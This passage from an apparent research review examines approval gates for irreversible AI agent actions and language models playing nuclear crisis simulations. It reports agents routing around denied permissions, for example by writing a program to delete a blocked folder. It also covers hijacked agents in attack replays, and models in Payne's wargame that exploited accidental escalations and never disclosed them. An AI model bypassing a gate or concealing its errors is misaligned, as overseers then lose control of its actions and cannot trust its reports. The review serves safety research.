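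POLAR addresses the design rule's gap over compensable actions by giving plans lower scores for larger losses. Nearly a third of the 979 plans it approved in one set of runs relied on compensation, such as cancelling a booking for a fee, and these scored 0.81 or 0.855. A threshold of 0.90 would have blocked all the plans that relied on compensation. The researchers chose both the scores and the threshold, so how sensibly the gate works depends on their judgement of how much a fee matters.

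### A suspicious laptop

*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) applies the rule to defending an office network, where there is a real opponent. The system raises an alarm when one computer makes 25 logins within ten seconds, a sign that an intruder may be trying stolen passwords. Suppose a laptop sets off this alarm at three in the morning. The system can gather more information by itself, since reading logs changes nothing. It then has several possible countermeasures.

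| Countermeasure | How to undo it | What may stay lost | Treatment in the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the laptop's current session | Log in again | Unsaved work | Automatic, after a second program checks the evidence |
| Isolate the laptop | Reconnect it | Work missed while it was offline | A person must approve |
| Block its part of the network | Lift the block | Whatever failed on other machines | A person must approve |
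| Wipe its disk | Restore a backup, if there is one | Recent files and traces of the intruder | A person must approve |

The design treats isolating a computer as irreversible, though reconnecting it takes only a moment. That is sensible for a computer that runs hospital equipment but probably too cautious for an office laptop. If somebody needed ten minutes to wake up and approve the step, the intruder could attempt another 1,500 logins at the same pace. Isolating the laptop immediately would do little harm if the alarm were false, and it would give people time to decide whether to wipe the disk. A quick reversible action can therefore allow time for a slow check on an irreversible one, which is a strong argument for the design rule.

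Blocking part of the network is harder to classify as reversible or irreversible. An administrator can lift the block in seconds, unless it also cuts off the administrator's own access. Vallabhaneni and colleagues propose testing each countermeasure on a simulated copy of the network first, to catch mistakes such as disconnecting the server that every other machine needs to find addresses. They also want the system to write a script for reversing each action.

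The paper describes these safeguards but reports no tests of them. The trained agent could choose only among four ways of gathering information and a final verdict, so it never selected a countermeasure. Its verdicts had a precision of 0.91, so if the system isolated every computer it accused, about one isolation in eleven would be a mistake.

The median response time was 6.3 seconds, measured until a recommendation appeared on the analyst's screen, so it excludes the time a person needs to approve it. Examining the network and reaching a decision took 0.17 seconds, while writing the explanation for the analyst took 3.8 seconds. The paper is also inconsistent about reversible countermeasures. One passage allows them to run after an automatic check, but another requires human approval for any change to the infrastructure.

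### How classification fails

All four designs depend on somebody sorting actions correctly. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) gave draft labels to 536 tools that AI agents use, on a five-step scale from no effect to irreversible. One of the two authors then rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions. Only 75 ratings matched the draft, while 67 were more severe and six were less severe. This is not a proper measure of agreement, because the reviewer helped write the paper and saw the suggestions, but it suggests that reasonable people can read the same definitions differently.

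Much of the difficulty is that the same action can be reversible in one setting and irreversible in another. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into web forms, closed the browser tab without saving and reopened it. Chromium and Firefox restored text typed in a plain box but Safari did not, and all three lost text typed in a more elaborate editor. Labelling "close tab" as always reversible or always irreversible would therefore be wrong in some of these cases.

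An undo can also do new damage. In one test, an agent edited a file, another person then edited the same file, and the researchers restored the version from before the agent's edit. Every time, this removed the agent's mistake but also erased the other person's work. A more careful procedure restored the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit, and otherwise left the problem to a person. In a fast-moving conflict, other people are always changing the situation, so the careful procedure would often undo nothing. An undo can also seem to work but lose information, as when a standard command for reversing a saved change in the version-control program Git restored the files but lost the record of an unfinished merge.

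Harmless steps can add up to an irreversible result. Reading a confidential document changes nothing, and sending a message may be part of an agent's job, but an agent that does both can leak a secret. Waghmare and Sufi's gate therefore becomes stricter after an agent has read any data. They replayed 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to see where different gates would have stopped it. In 29 of these runs, an attacker had hijacked the agent and the researchers could identify the harmful action.

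| Gate | Harmful actions stopped, of 29 | Requests for approval in 1,209 ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| Asks only about high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Asks about actions that write but not those that only read | 18 | 1,895 |
| Also takes account of what the agent has read | 29 | 1,904 |

The gate that required a person's approval only for severe actions missed two-thirds of the 29 attacks. When the gate also tracked what the agent had read, it caught all 29 with almost no extra overhead, but catching the last 11 depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak. The count assumes that a person would have refused each harmful request.

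The best gate would have interrupted more than one in five of the 8,761 calls in the ordinary runs, which could slow the work considerably. If it had stopped only for irreversible actions, and these were as common as in Anthropic's study, where Anthropic classed 0.8 per cent of calls as irreversible, it would have interrupted about one in 125. One reason for the difference is that Waghmare and Sufi's gate also stops for compensable actions and any action it does not recognise. The tasks also differ, and the same gate may stop far more often in some kinds of work than in others.

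Refusing one step may not prevent the result either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents look for another route when a user denies them permission. If a gate blocks the command that deletes a folder, the agent may write a short program to delete it instead, which the gate would also have to detect.

The most serious problem for military use is that an action one side can reverse may not be reversible for its opponent. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for calling an action fully restorable: somebody has recorded the earlier state, the agent can restore it alone, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. In a conflict, the opponent is an outsider who is watching closely, so hardly any action the opponent notices is fully restorable by this standard.

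Jamming a missile-warning satellite raises the same problem, because restoring the signal may not stop the opponent's alert in time. The four designs classify actions from the point of view of the agent and its user, because a retailer does not retaliate over a cancelled order. A military list of irreversible actions would need input from people who study how the opponent interprets such actions, and they would often have to guess.

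### What the person at the gate adds

Even with a perfect classifier, a person still has to decide whether to allow each flagged action. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages.

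People who had to approve every action blocked these seven about 60 per cent of the time. That rises to about 68 per cent if we exclude a phone call to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 people allowed and many would find helpful. Twelve of the 34 approved the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet, the clearest irreversible action in the test. The 65 per cent who caught this mistake fall short of the 90 per cent catch rate for irreversible mistakes assumed in the earlier calculation of lasting errors.

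Reviewers also never see the actions that the classifier misses. Yan separately tested a language model that sorted tools by their consequences, and it failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools that a user's rule should have blocked. A gate with that miss rate, and with reviewers who caught 65 per cent of the mistakes they were shown, would stop about 56 per cent of all mistakes. The true figure could be higher, because Yan chose many of the tools for being ambiguous or high-stakes, and trained staff may be more careful than volunteers playing a game.

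Yan found little evidence that people look harder at each request when they see fewer of them, as supporters of the design rule hope. For a second group, an AI reviewer approved eight of the harmless actions and forwarded the other ten, including all seven that went too far. This group saw 10 requests instead of 18 and blocked 54 per cent of the seven, no more than the first group.

A third group wrote their own rules in advance and saw about 11 requests each, but blocked only 40 per cent. They could have forbidden whole categories of action, such as deleting things, but they set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask me" and then usually said yes. Yan assigned some late recruits only to this group, so assignment was not fully random. The sessions lasted about 11 minutes, which is too short to show what happens after months of requests.

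Surveys and incident reports suggest that those months make people careless. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 users said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to make them go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 105 of 290 reports of trouble with agents and files partly to failures of user review. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent approve its own actions, and in 31 the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, approving a request to run a program called "setup" permits whatever the program contains, even though the request looks routine.

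Anthropic found that experienced users approve more automatically. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working could produce this pattern, as could trust that the agent has earned. It recommends that each request include a label showing whether the user could recover from the action. This change is easy to make, but it helps only if the label is right.

Even an alert reviewer may trust a machine too much, a problem known as automation bias. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task in a national security setting, with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI slightly distrusted it. Those who knew a little more tended to trust it too readily, a tendency that levelled off among those who knew the most. Results also varied with the difficulty of the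 task and how competent the adviser was said to be. A short introduction to AI could therefore make reviewers worse by making them less cautious and too confident in the system.

Proper training may help. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) finds that people at the US Military Academy are less prone to automation bias than the general public. The academy selects its students, so they may have been less prone to this bias before training. According to the study, some risks also come from senior officers' decisions about how to use AI, and training operators will not fix those.

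Hill and Gerras (2026), who teach at the US Army War College, think human approval will fail in intense warfare however good the people are. They argue that as decisions pile up, officers will approve them in bundles, defer to the software or quietly change its settings so that fewer decisions reach them. Israel has reportedly used an AI system called Lavender to choose bombing targets in Gaza, and Hill and Gerras quote a user who spent 20 seconds on each target and felt like "a stamp of approval". At that pace, one person could approve the 1,000 strikes of the first day of the Iran war in less than six hours.

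The article supports its argument with a few examples but no measurements. The argument applies best to bombing campaigns, where irreversible actions are common, because a reviewer who faces few such actions may be able to keep up.

People contribute more when they know something the machine does not. Mozannar and colleagues had the same language model play both their agent and a simulated user on a set of difficult research questions. When the user had notes on how to solve each task, the agent's success rate rose from 30 to 52 per cent, although it asked for help in only 10 per cent of tasks. The improvement therefore came from the notes and not from greater intelligence. The simulated user did more than a reviewer does, since it also commented on plans and sometimes supplied the final answer. Still, the result is a reason to give the person at a gate a separate source of evidence, like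 those that helped officers recognise false missile alarms.

### Delays, second approvers and hourly limits

There are kinds of gate other than approval by one person, but none of the four designs includes a comparison with them. Vallabhaneni and colleagues mention limits on the rate of actions but do not test them. The comparison here therefore rests on simple calculations and on the earlier cases.

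| Kind of gate | What it can catch | What it misses | What happens if nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | Mistakes that a person can recognise | Mistakes that look right on the screen | Nothing |
| Fixed delay | Mistakes that come to light while the action waits | Mistakes that nobody is looking for | The action goes ahead |
| Second approver | Mistakes that only one of the two overlooks | Errors in evidence that both rely on | Nothing |
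| Hourly limit | Floods of mistakes | The first few mistakes of each hour | Actions go ahead up to the limit |

A fixed delay before an irreversible action gives people time to cancel it, as when an email program waits before sending. If people take ten minutes on average to notice a mistake, and these times follow the exponential pattern used earlier, a ten-minute delay lets them catch 63 per cent of mistakes and a thirty-minute delay 95 per cent. Nobody has to approve the correct actions, so fatigue matters less. But every correct action has to wait too, and the delay doesn't help if no new information arrives and nobody is watching. The action also goes ahead if the people watching lose contact, which is dangerous for a missile but reasonable for isolating a laptop.

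A second approver helps only to the extent that the two people make different mistakes. If each approves 35 per cent of wrongful deletions, as in Yan's experiment, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will approve about 12 per cent. If a fifth of wrongful deletions look convincing to everyone, both will approve about 23 per cent. Nuclear two-person rules have the same weakness when the order rests on a false warning. Two approvers also refuse more of the actions a task requires. In Yan's experiment, people who had to approve each action allowed 94 per cent of the required ones, so two independent approvers would allow about 89 per cent. Each may also check less carefully, expecting the other to find any problem.

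An hourly limit on actions requires no judgement. If a faulty agent tried to wipe 1,000 computers and the limit were five an hour, people would have an hour to notice before it wiped a sixth. But a limit doesn't prevent a single terrible mistake, such as launching one missile.

A limit can also protect the reviewers. A reviewer who needs three minutes to check an action properly can check 20 an hour. The machine in the earlier example took about 42 irreversible actions an hour, so with one reviewer and a limit of 20, its owners would have to choose openly between hiring more reviewers and slowing the machine down. Without a limit, the reviewer has to keep up by spending less time on each action, and the records will still show that a person approved every one. Commanders could raise the limit in an emergency, but they would have to do so deliberately, and an investigator could later see who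 raised it and when.

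## Wargames, simulations and survey experiments

Unlike tests on office software, wargames, simulations and survey experiments include an armed opponent, although an imaginary one.

### A wargame with autonomous weapons

In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND drew on a wargame about a future conflict. In the scenario, which Wong described in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), China dominated its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and everyone had AI and autonomous systems. The researchers wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed would make a conflict escalate at machine speed. They concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game.

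Players could choose how much freedom to give their machines, and they used these settings to signal resolve. Suppose Japan sets its drone boats to return fire without approval, to show that it will defend a strait. If a Chinese drone fires a warning shot and the boats treat it as an attack, they will shoot before anyone in Tokyo can change the setting. A check on irreversible actions therefore has to cover any change of settings that lets weapons fire without approval, even if officers can reverse that change in seconds.

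The researchers also expected machines to be worse than people at interpreting deterrence signals, especially signals of de-escalation. If so, undoing a mistake in time may not be enough, because a machine on the other side might not detect that its opponent had backed off.

A single game, like the one Wong and colleagues ran, can show that this kind of escalation is possible, but not how often it happens. To attribute the escalation to the machines' speed, they would have needed other players to face the same crisis with slower machines. Designers and umpires also decide how the machines in a wargame behave, so the result depends partly on their expectations. The researchers called their report exploratory and recommended more games.

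Autonomous forces also differ from crewed ones in ways other than speed. Breaking Defense (2024) describes a later game about a South China Sea crisis in which China and the United States both deployed large forces of drones, uncrewed boats and small submarines. People steered some of them remotely, which sharply limits what operators can perceive even when the radio link works, and so could cause more mistakes at any speed.

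A Sasakawa Peace Foundation article discussing the RAND game lists three new situations: people deterring machines, machines deterring people, and machines deterring each other. Researchers have since tested the last two in more controlled ways.

### Three language models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London used three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, to play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in each game. Each pair of models played six games and each model played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The simulation extends work by Rivera and colleagues (2024). According to Stanford HAI, they found that five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict.

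In every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had committed. They chose from 30 options adapted from Kahn's ladder, ranging from complete surrender to nuclear attacks on the opponent's capital and population centres. Payne gave each option a value between −95 and 1,000, but the models saw only written descriptions of the options, not the values.

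Nine games were open-ended and could last up to 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the side with more territory at that point won. The table's win counts exclude games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Wins, open-ended | Wins, deadline | Average action, open-ended | Average action, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
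| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

Deadlines made GPT-5.2 escalate much further but had little effect on how far the other two models escalated. In open-ended games, GPT-5.2's highest action per game had a median of 175 on the escalation scale, which meant moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. In games with a deadline, the median was 900, midway between threatening the opponent's cities and making final preparations to strike them.

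These values measure how extreme an action is, not whether it can be reversed. A government can withdraw the threat against cities, at 850, but it cannot undo the tactical nuclear strike, at 450. Payne counts every action from 450 upwards as reaching the level of tactical nuclear use, which at least one side did in 20 of the 21 games. Because that count includes both strikes and threats, it is weak evidence of how often the models did something irreversible.

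The rules also rewarded escalation. In each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, although threats against cities earned much less unless somebody had already used a nuclear weapon. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession. Payne finds this alarming and suggests that training may have made the models unwilling to give in. But a player who conceded under these rules would usually have lost ground, which is a simpler explanation for at least part of the result.

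### A deadline is not a faster tempo

Payne set deadlines in turns, not minutes. The models went through the same stages of reasoning in every turn, whether or not the game had a deadline. Games with deadlines averaged 11 turns, compared with 22 for games without them, so the models made fewer decisions. The simulation therefore does not test whether faster decision-making causes escalation.

A deadline affects whether a player can make up for holding back. In one game, GPT-5.2 and Claude competed for mineral rights that would go entirely to whoever controlled more territory after turn 15. GPT-5.2 was behind going into the last turn. It reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that there was no later turn in which to recover, and it launched a tactical nuclear strike and won. In an open-ended game, it could have waited and tried something else, but the deadline made the loss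 from waiting irreversible, which gave it a reason to take an irreversible action.

Governments that fear losing their missiles on the ground face the same problem. The result therefore supports the idea that irreversibility matters, but a rule based only on the action does not account for the harm that waiting can cause.

Other differences between the games could also explain the change. Every deadline came with its own story. In one, Payne told the models that whoever struck first would probably survive and that whoever hesitated faced annihilation. In another, he told them that defeat meant the end of the government and that they had to consider all options. None of the open-ended stories threatened national destruction. Payne acknowledges that he could not fully separate the deadlines from the stories. GPT-5.2 also faced different opponents. Excluding games against itself, it played the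 erratic Gemini in one of four open-ended games and five of eight deadline games.

Nothing in the mineral contest threatened national survival, which suggests that the stories don't fully explain the results. A better test would keep one story, vary only the deadline and repeat each version many times.

### Accidents that nobody explained

Payne also included an accident rule. Whenever a model chose an action at the level of nuclear signalling or above, the simulation had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three rungs higher. The model that had made the choice was told that this was an accident, but its opponent saw only the more extreme action.

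The simulation reached full strategic nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, by turn 4 of the game about a first strike. In the other two cases, the accident rule raised a choice by GPT-5.2 that was already extreme. In one, GPT-5.2 chose the final warning, at 950, and the rule moved it up one rung. In the other, GPT-5.2 chose several tactical nuclear strikes, at 725, and described them as strictly limited to military targets, but the rule moved the choice up three rungs, to an attack on cities. Payne writes in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose full nuclear war, but he makes clear in the main text that it did not.

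Claude never reached full nuclear war. Payne interprets this as a firm limit on what it would do, but it may also have been lucky. By his count, Claude reached exactly 850, two rungs below the top, ten times. If each of those actions had a 10 per cent chance of accidentally rising by one, two or three rungs, with each rise equally likely, there was about a 50 per cent chance that at least one would become full nuclear war.

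There were 46 accidents in 18 of the 21 games. Payne had prompted the models to consider telling their opponents that an accident was unintended, but none ever did. Some planned to take advantage of the accidents instead. After one, Gemini reasoned that its opponent now thought it more reckless than it was, and decided to use this reputation to keep its territory.

Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. After an accident by Claude, GPT-5.2 identified the mismatch between Claude's actions and its announcements, but concluded that Claude was unreliable and inclined to escalate. Models that caused accidents had the information contrition requires, that they were at fault, but did not use it to repair the damage. Governments have at least sometimes done better, as after the Belgrade bombing and India's accidental missile launch.

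The simulation cannot show whether undoing an error would have helped, because the opponent saw each accident as soon as the turn ended and players had no chance to reverse it. A small change would make the simulation a better test of the claim. In half the games, Payne could let players cancel an accidental action before the opponent moved again, then compare what happened next with the other half.

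### Asking the same question five times

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested how stable such choices are. The researchers, from the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. They varied which country the model was advising and added sentences that increased the pressure. This produced 9,514 prompts, and eight models answered each one five times.

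In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using either conventional or nuclear force. Models gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 per cent of these prompts, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For 24 per cent of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

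Some of this variation comes from the method. Jensen and colleagues ran the models at a setting that adds randomness and shuffled the options each time, though the order had little overall effect on the models' answers. Human experts might also disagree or change their minds, but the researchers did not collect human answers.

In the study by Jensen and colleagues, every model recommended actual nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers on escalation, whereas nuclear strikes were common in Payne's games. GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. Its rate of nuclear threats and strikes rose by 4.2 percentage points when Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. Its behaviour changed far more under Payne's deadlines. The comparison is rough, since Jensen and colleagues asked isolated questions and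 Payne scored a long contest, but it suggests that the rules of the contest caused much of the escalation.

Instability matters for gates because some developers use a language model to approve another model's actions. Suppose the approving model wrongly allows a dangerous action one time in five. If a fast agent can submit the same request five times, and each answer is independent, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one will be approved. The gate therefore has to keep a record of refused requests. Developers could also ask the approving model several times and send any request with mixed answers to a person. This check would miss errors that the model makes consistently. Gemini, for example, gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

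### Threats that a machine would carry out

Machines can also affect a crisis by frightening people. Schelling's theory of threats that nobody can call off implies that an automated threat should be more convincing than one a leader can cancel. The Soviet Union built something close to an automated threat, a system known as Dead Hand or Perimeter. Once officials switched it on, it looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker, who still had to decide whether to use it.

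*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested the theory with a story set in 2030. Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, and President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon immediately if NATO uses missiles or aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version, Putin would decide whether to launch, while in the other a computer would launch automatically when Russia's warning systems detected a NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed the order.

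| Group | People | Effect of automation on the expected chance of nuclear use | Effect on willingness to defy the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| British public, September 2023 | 800 | Up 12.3 points | Lower; strong opposition rose from 10.9 to 20 per cent |
| British public, February 2024 | About 1,060 | Higher | Slightly lower, but possibly chance |
| Members of the UK Parliament, October 2024 | 117 | None; about 39 per cent in both versions | About 9 points lower |

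The second survey left out the sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. This may explain why automation had a weaker effect on people's willingness to back down in that survey. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) states that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. The members of parliament (MPs), who each read both versions in random order, were more willing to back down when the threat was automated but did not find it more credible.

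Oddly, the MPs became more cautious without thinking a nuclear attack any more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have felt less sure of their estimates, or thought an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse for backing down. With 117 MPs, the effect amounts to about ten or eleven people. It is unlikely to be pure chance, but the true effect could be much smaller.

Both versions of the experiment threatened an immediate launch, and a nuclear strike is equally irreversible whoever orders it. The experiment therefore tested the effect of a gate, meaning a person who could still refuse, and not the effect of speed or reversibility. A leader who wants to win a confrontation has a reason to remove the gate, and to do so publicly, because an automated system can only frighten opponents who know about it. An officer responsible for the gate might face pressure to remove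 it during a crisis, when doing so is most dangerous.

The advantage seems small compared with the risk. Suppose automation makes an opponent nine percentage points more likely to give way, and a nuclear war would be 100 times as bad as winning the dispute would be good. Automation is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of an accidental war by less than about one in 1,100. Members of the public in the first survey thought it would raise that chance by more than 13 percentage points. The MPs saw no significant difference in that chance, and neither group had special knowledge of how reliable such a system would be. Even in the first survey, more than 40 per cent of respondents supported defying the automated threat.

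In the experiment, MPs had to say whether they supported hypothetical NATO air strikes, which would be irreversible, against an automated opponent. The opponent's machine made them more reluctant. Gates are meant to allow for such caution, but an aggressor could exploit it in a country that keeps its gates. The experiment asked only about defying the threat or holding back, so it cannot show whether people would prefer another option, such as sabotaging the machine or building one of their own.

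Promises to keep people in control would be one defence against this temptation. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including Russia, have said in some form that people will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But Schwartz and Horowitz write that Russia has made no such pledge. If researchers can disagree about whether a promise exists, an opponent in a crisis is unlikely to rely on it.

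### An experiment that could test the claim

None of these studies holds decision speed constant while varying whether an error can be undone. A wargame could do this. Two players would command rival navies in a strait for an hour. At a random moment, one navy's software would disable an enemy patrol ship without orders, hurting nobody. The player commanding that ship would see the same alarm in every game. In some games the software would restore the ship's engines before that player's next move, and in others the engines would be beyond repair.

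Players would move every ten minutes in slow games and every minute in fast ones. The experimenters would count how many games end with somebody deliberately firing a missile.

| Group | Pace | Software errors in the hour | Ships restored? | Missile fire if the claim is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Slow | 1 | Yes | Rare |
| B | Slow | 1 | No | Occasional |
| C | Fast | 10 | Yes | Rare |
| D | Fast | 10 | No | Common |
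| E | Fast | 1 | No | Occasional, as in B |

The error rate per move is the same in groups A to D, so the faster players suffer ten times as many errors. If the claim is right, the extra errors should matter greatly when the damage lasts and very little when the software repairs it. Group E is there to test whether speed does harm in some other way. Its players move as fast as those in group D but suffer only one lasting error, so they should behave like the slow players in group B. If they fire much more often than group B, speed is probably harming their judgement.

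Fast players also have more opportunities to fire for reasons unrelated to the errors. Two more groups, one slow and one fast, should therefore play a version without the errors. In another version, the navy at fault would send a message explaining the mistake but leave the ship disabled. If the message calms the victim as much as a repair does, the victim's interpretation of the mistake matters more than its reversibility.

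A ship that never moves again is a greater loss than one that stops for a minute, so the experiment could confound permanence with the amount of harm. The classes that Zhai and colleagues use for AI agents suggest a way to separate the two. In a compensable version, the navy at fault would immediately hand over an identical ship. The victim's navy would be as strong as if the engines had restarted, although its own ship would still be lost. The experimenters should leave out deaths at first, because killing sailors changes both the amount of harm and its permanence.

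If a fifth of games ended in missile fire in groups A, B and C, and two-fifths did in group D, the experiment would need about 140 games per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that speed does more harm when damage lasts. The seven main groups would together require almost 1,000 games and 2,000 players. Language models could play that many games cheaply, which would help to find faults in the design, but they are poor substitutes for people because their behaviour is unstable and they provide no information about accidents.

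A survey would be a cheaper first step. Respondents would read that an opponent's software had mistakenly jammed a warning satellite. The versions would differ only in whether the opponent restored the signal before the respondents' government had to respond. With about 250 people reading each version, researchers could reliably detect a difference of 12 or 13 percentage points in support for retaliation.

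Experimenters could then use the same wargame to compare two kinds of gate. One group would need approval only for irreversible actions, while another would have a limit on how many actions of any kind its software could take in ten minutes. The experimenters should record how often each group lost a ship while waiting for approval and how often it fired by mistake. Naval officers should play at least some of these games, since they know the dangers of waiting and would be the ones operating the gate.
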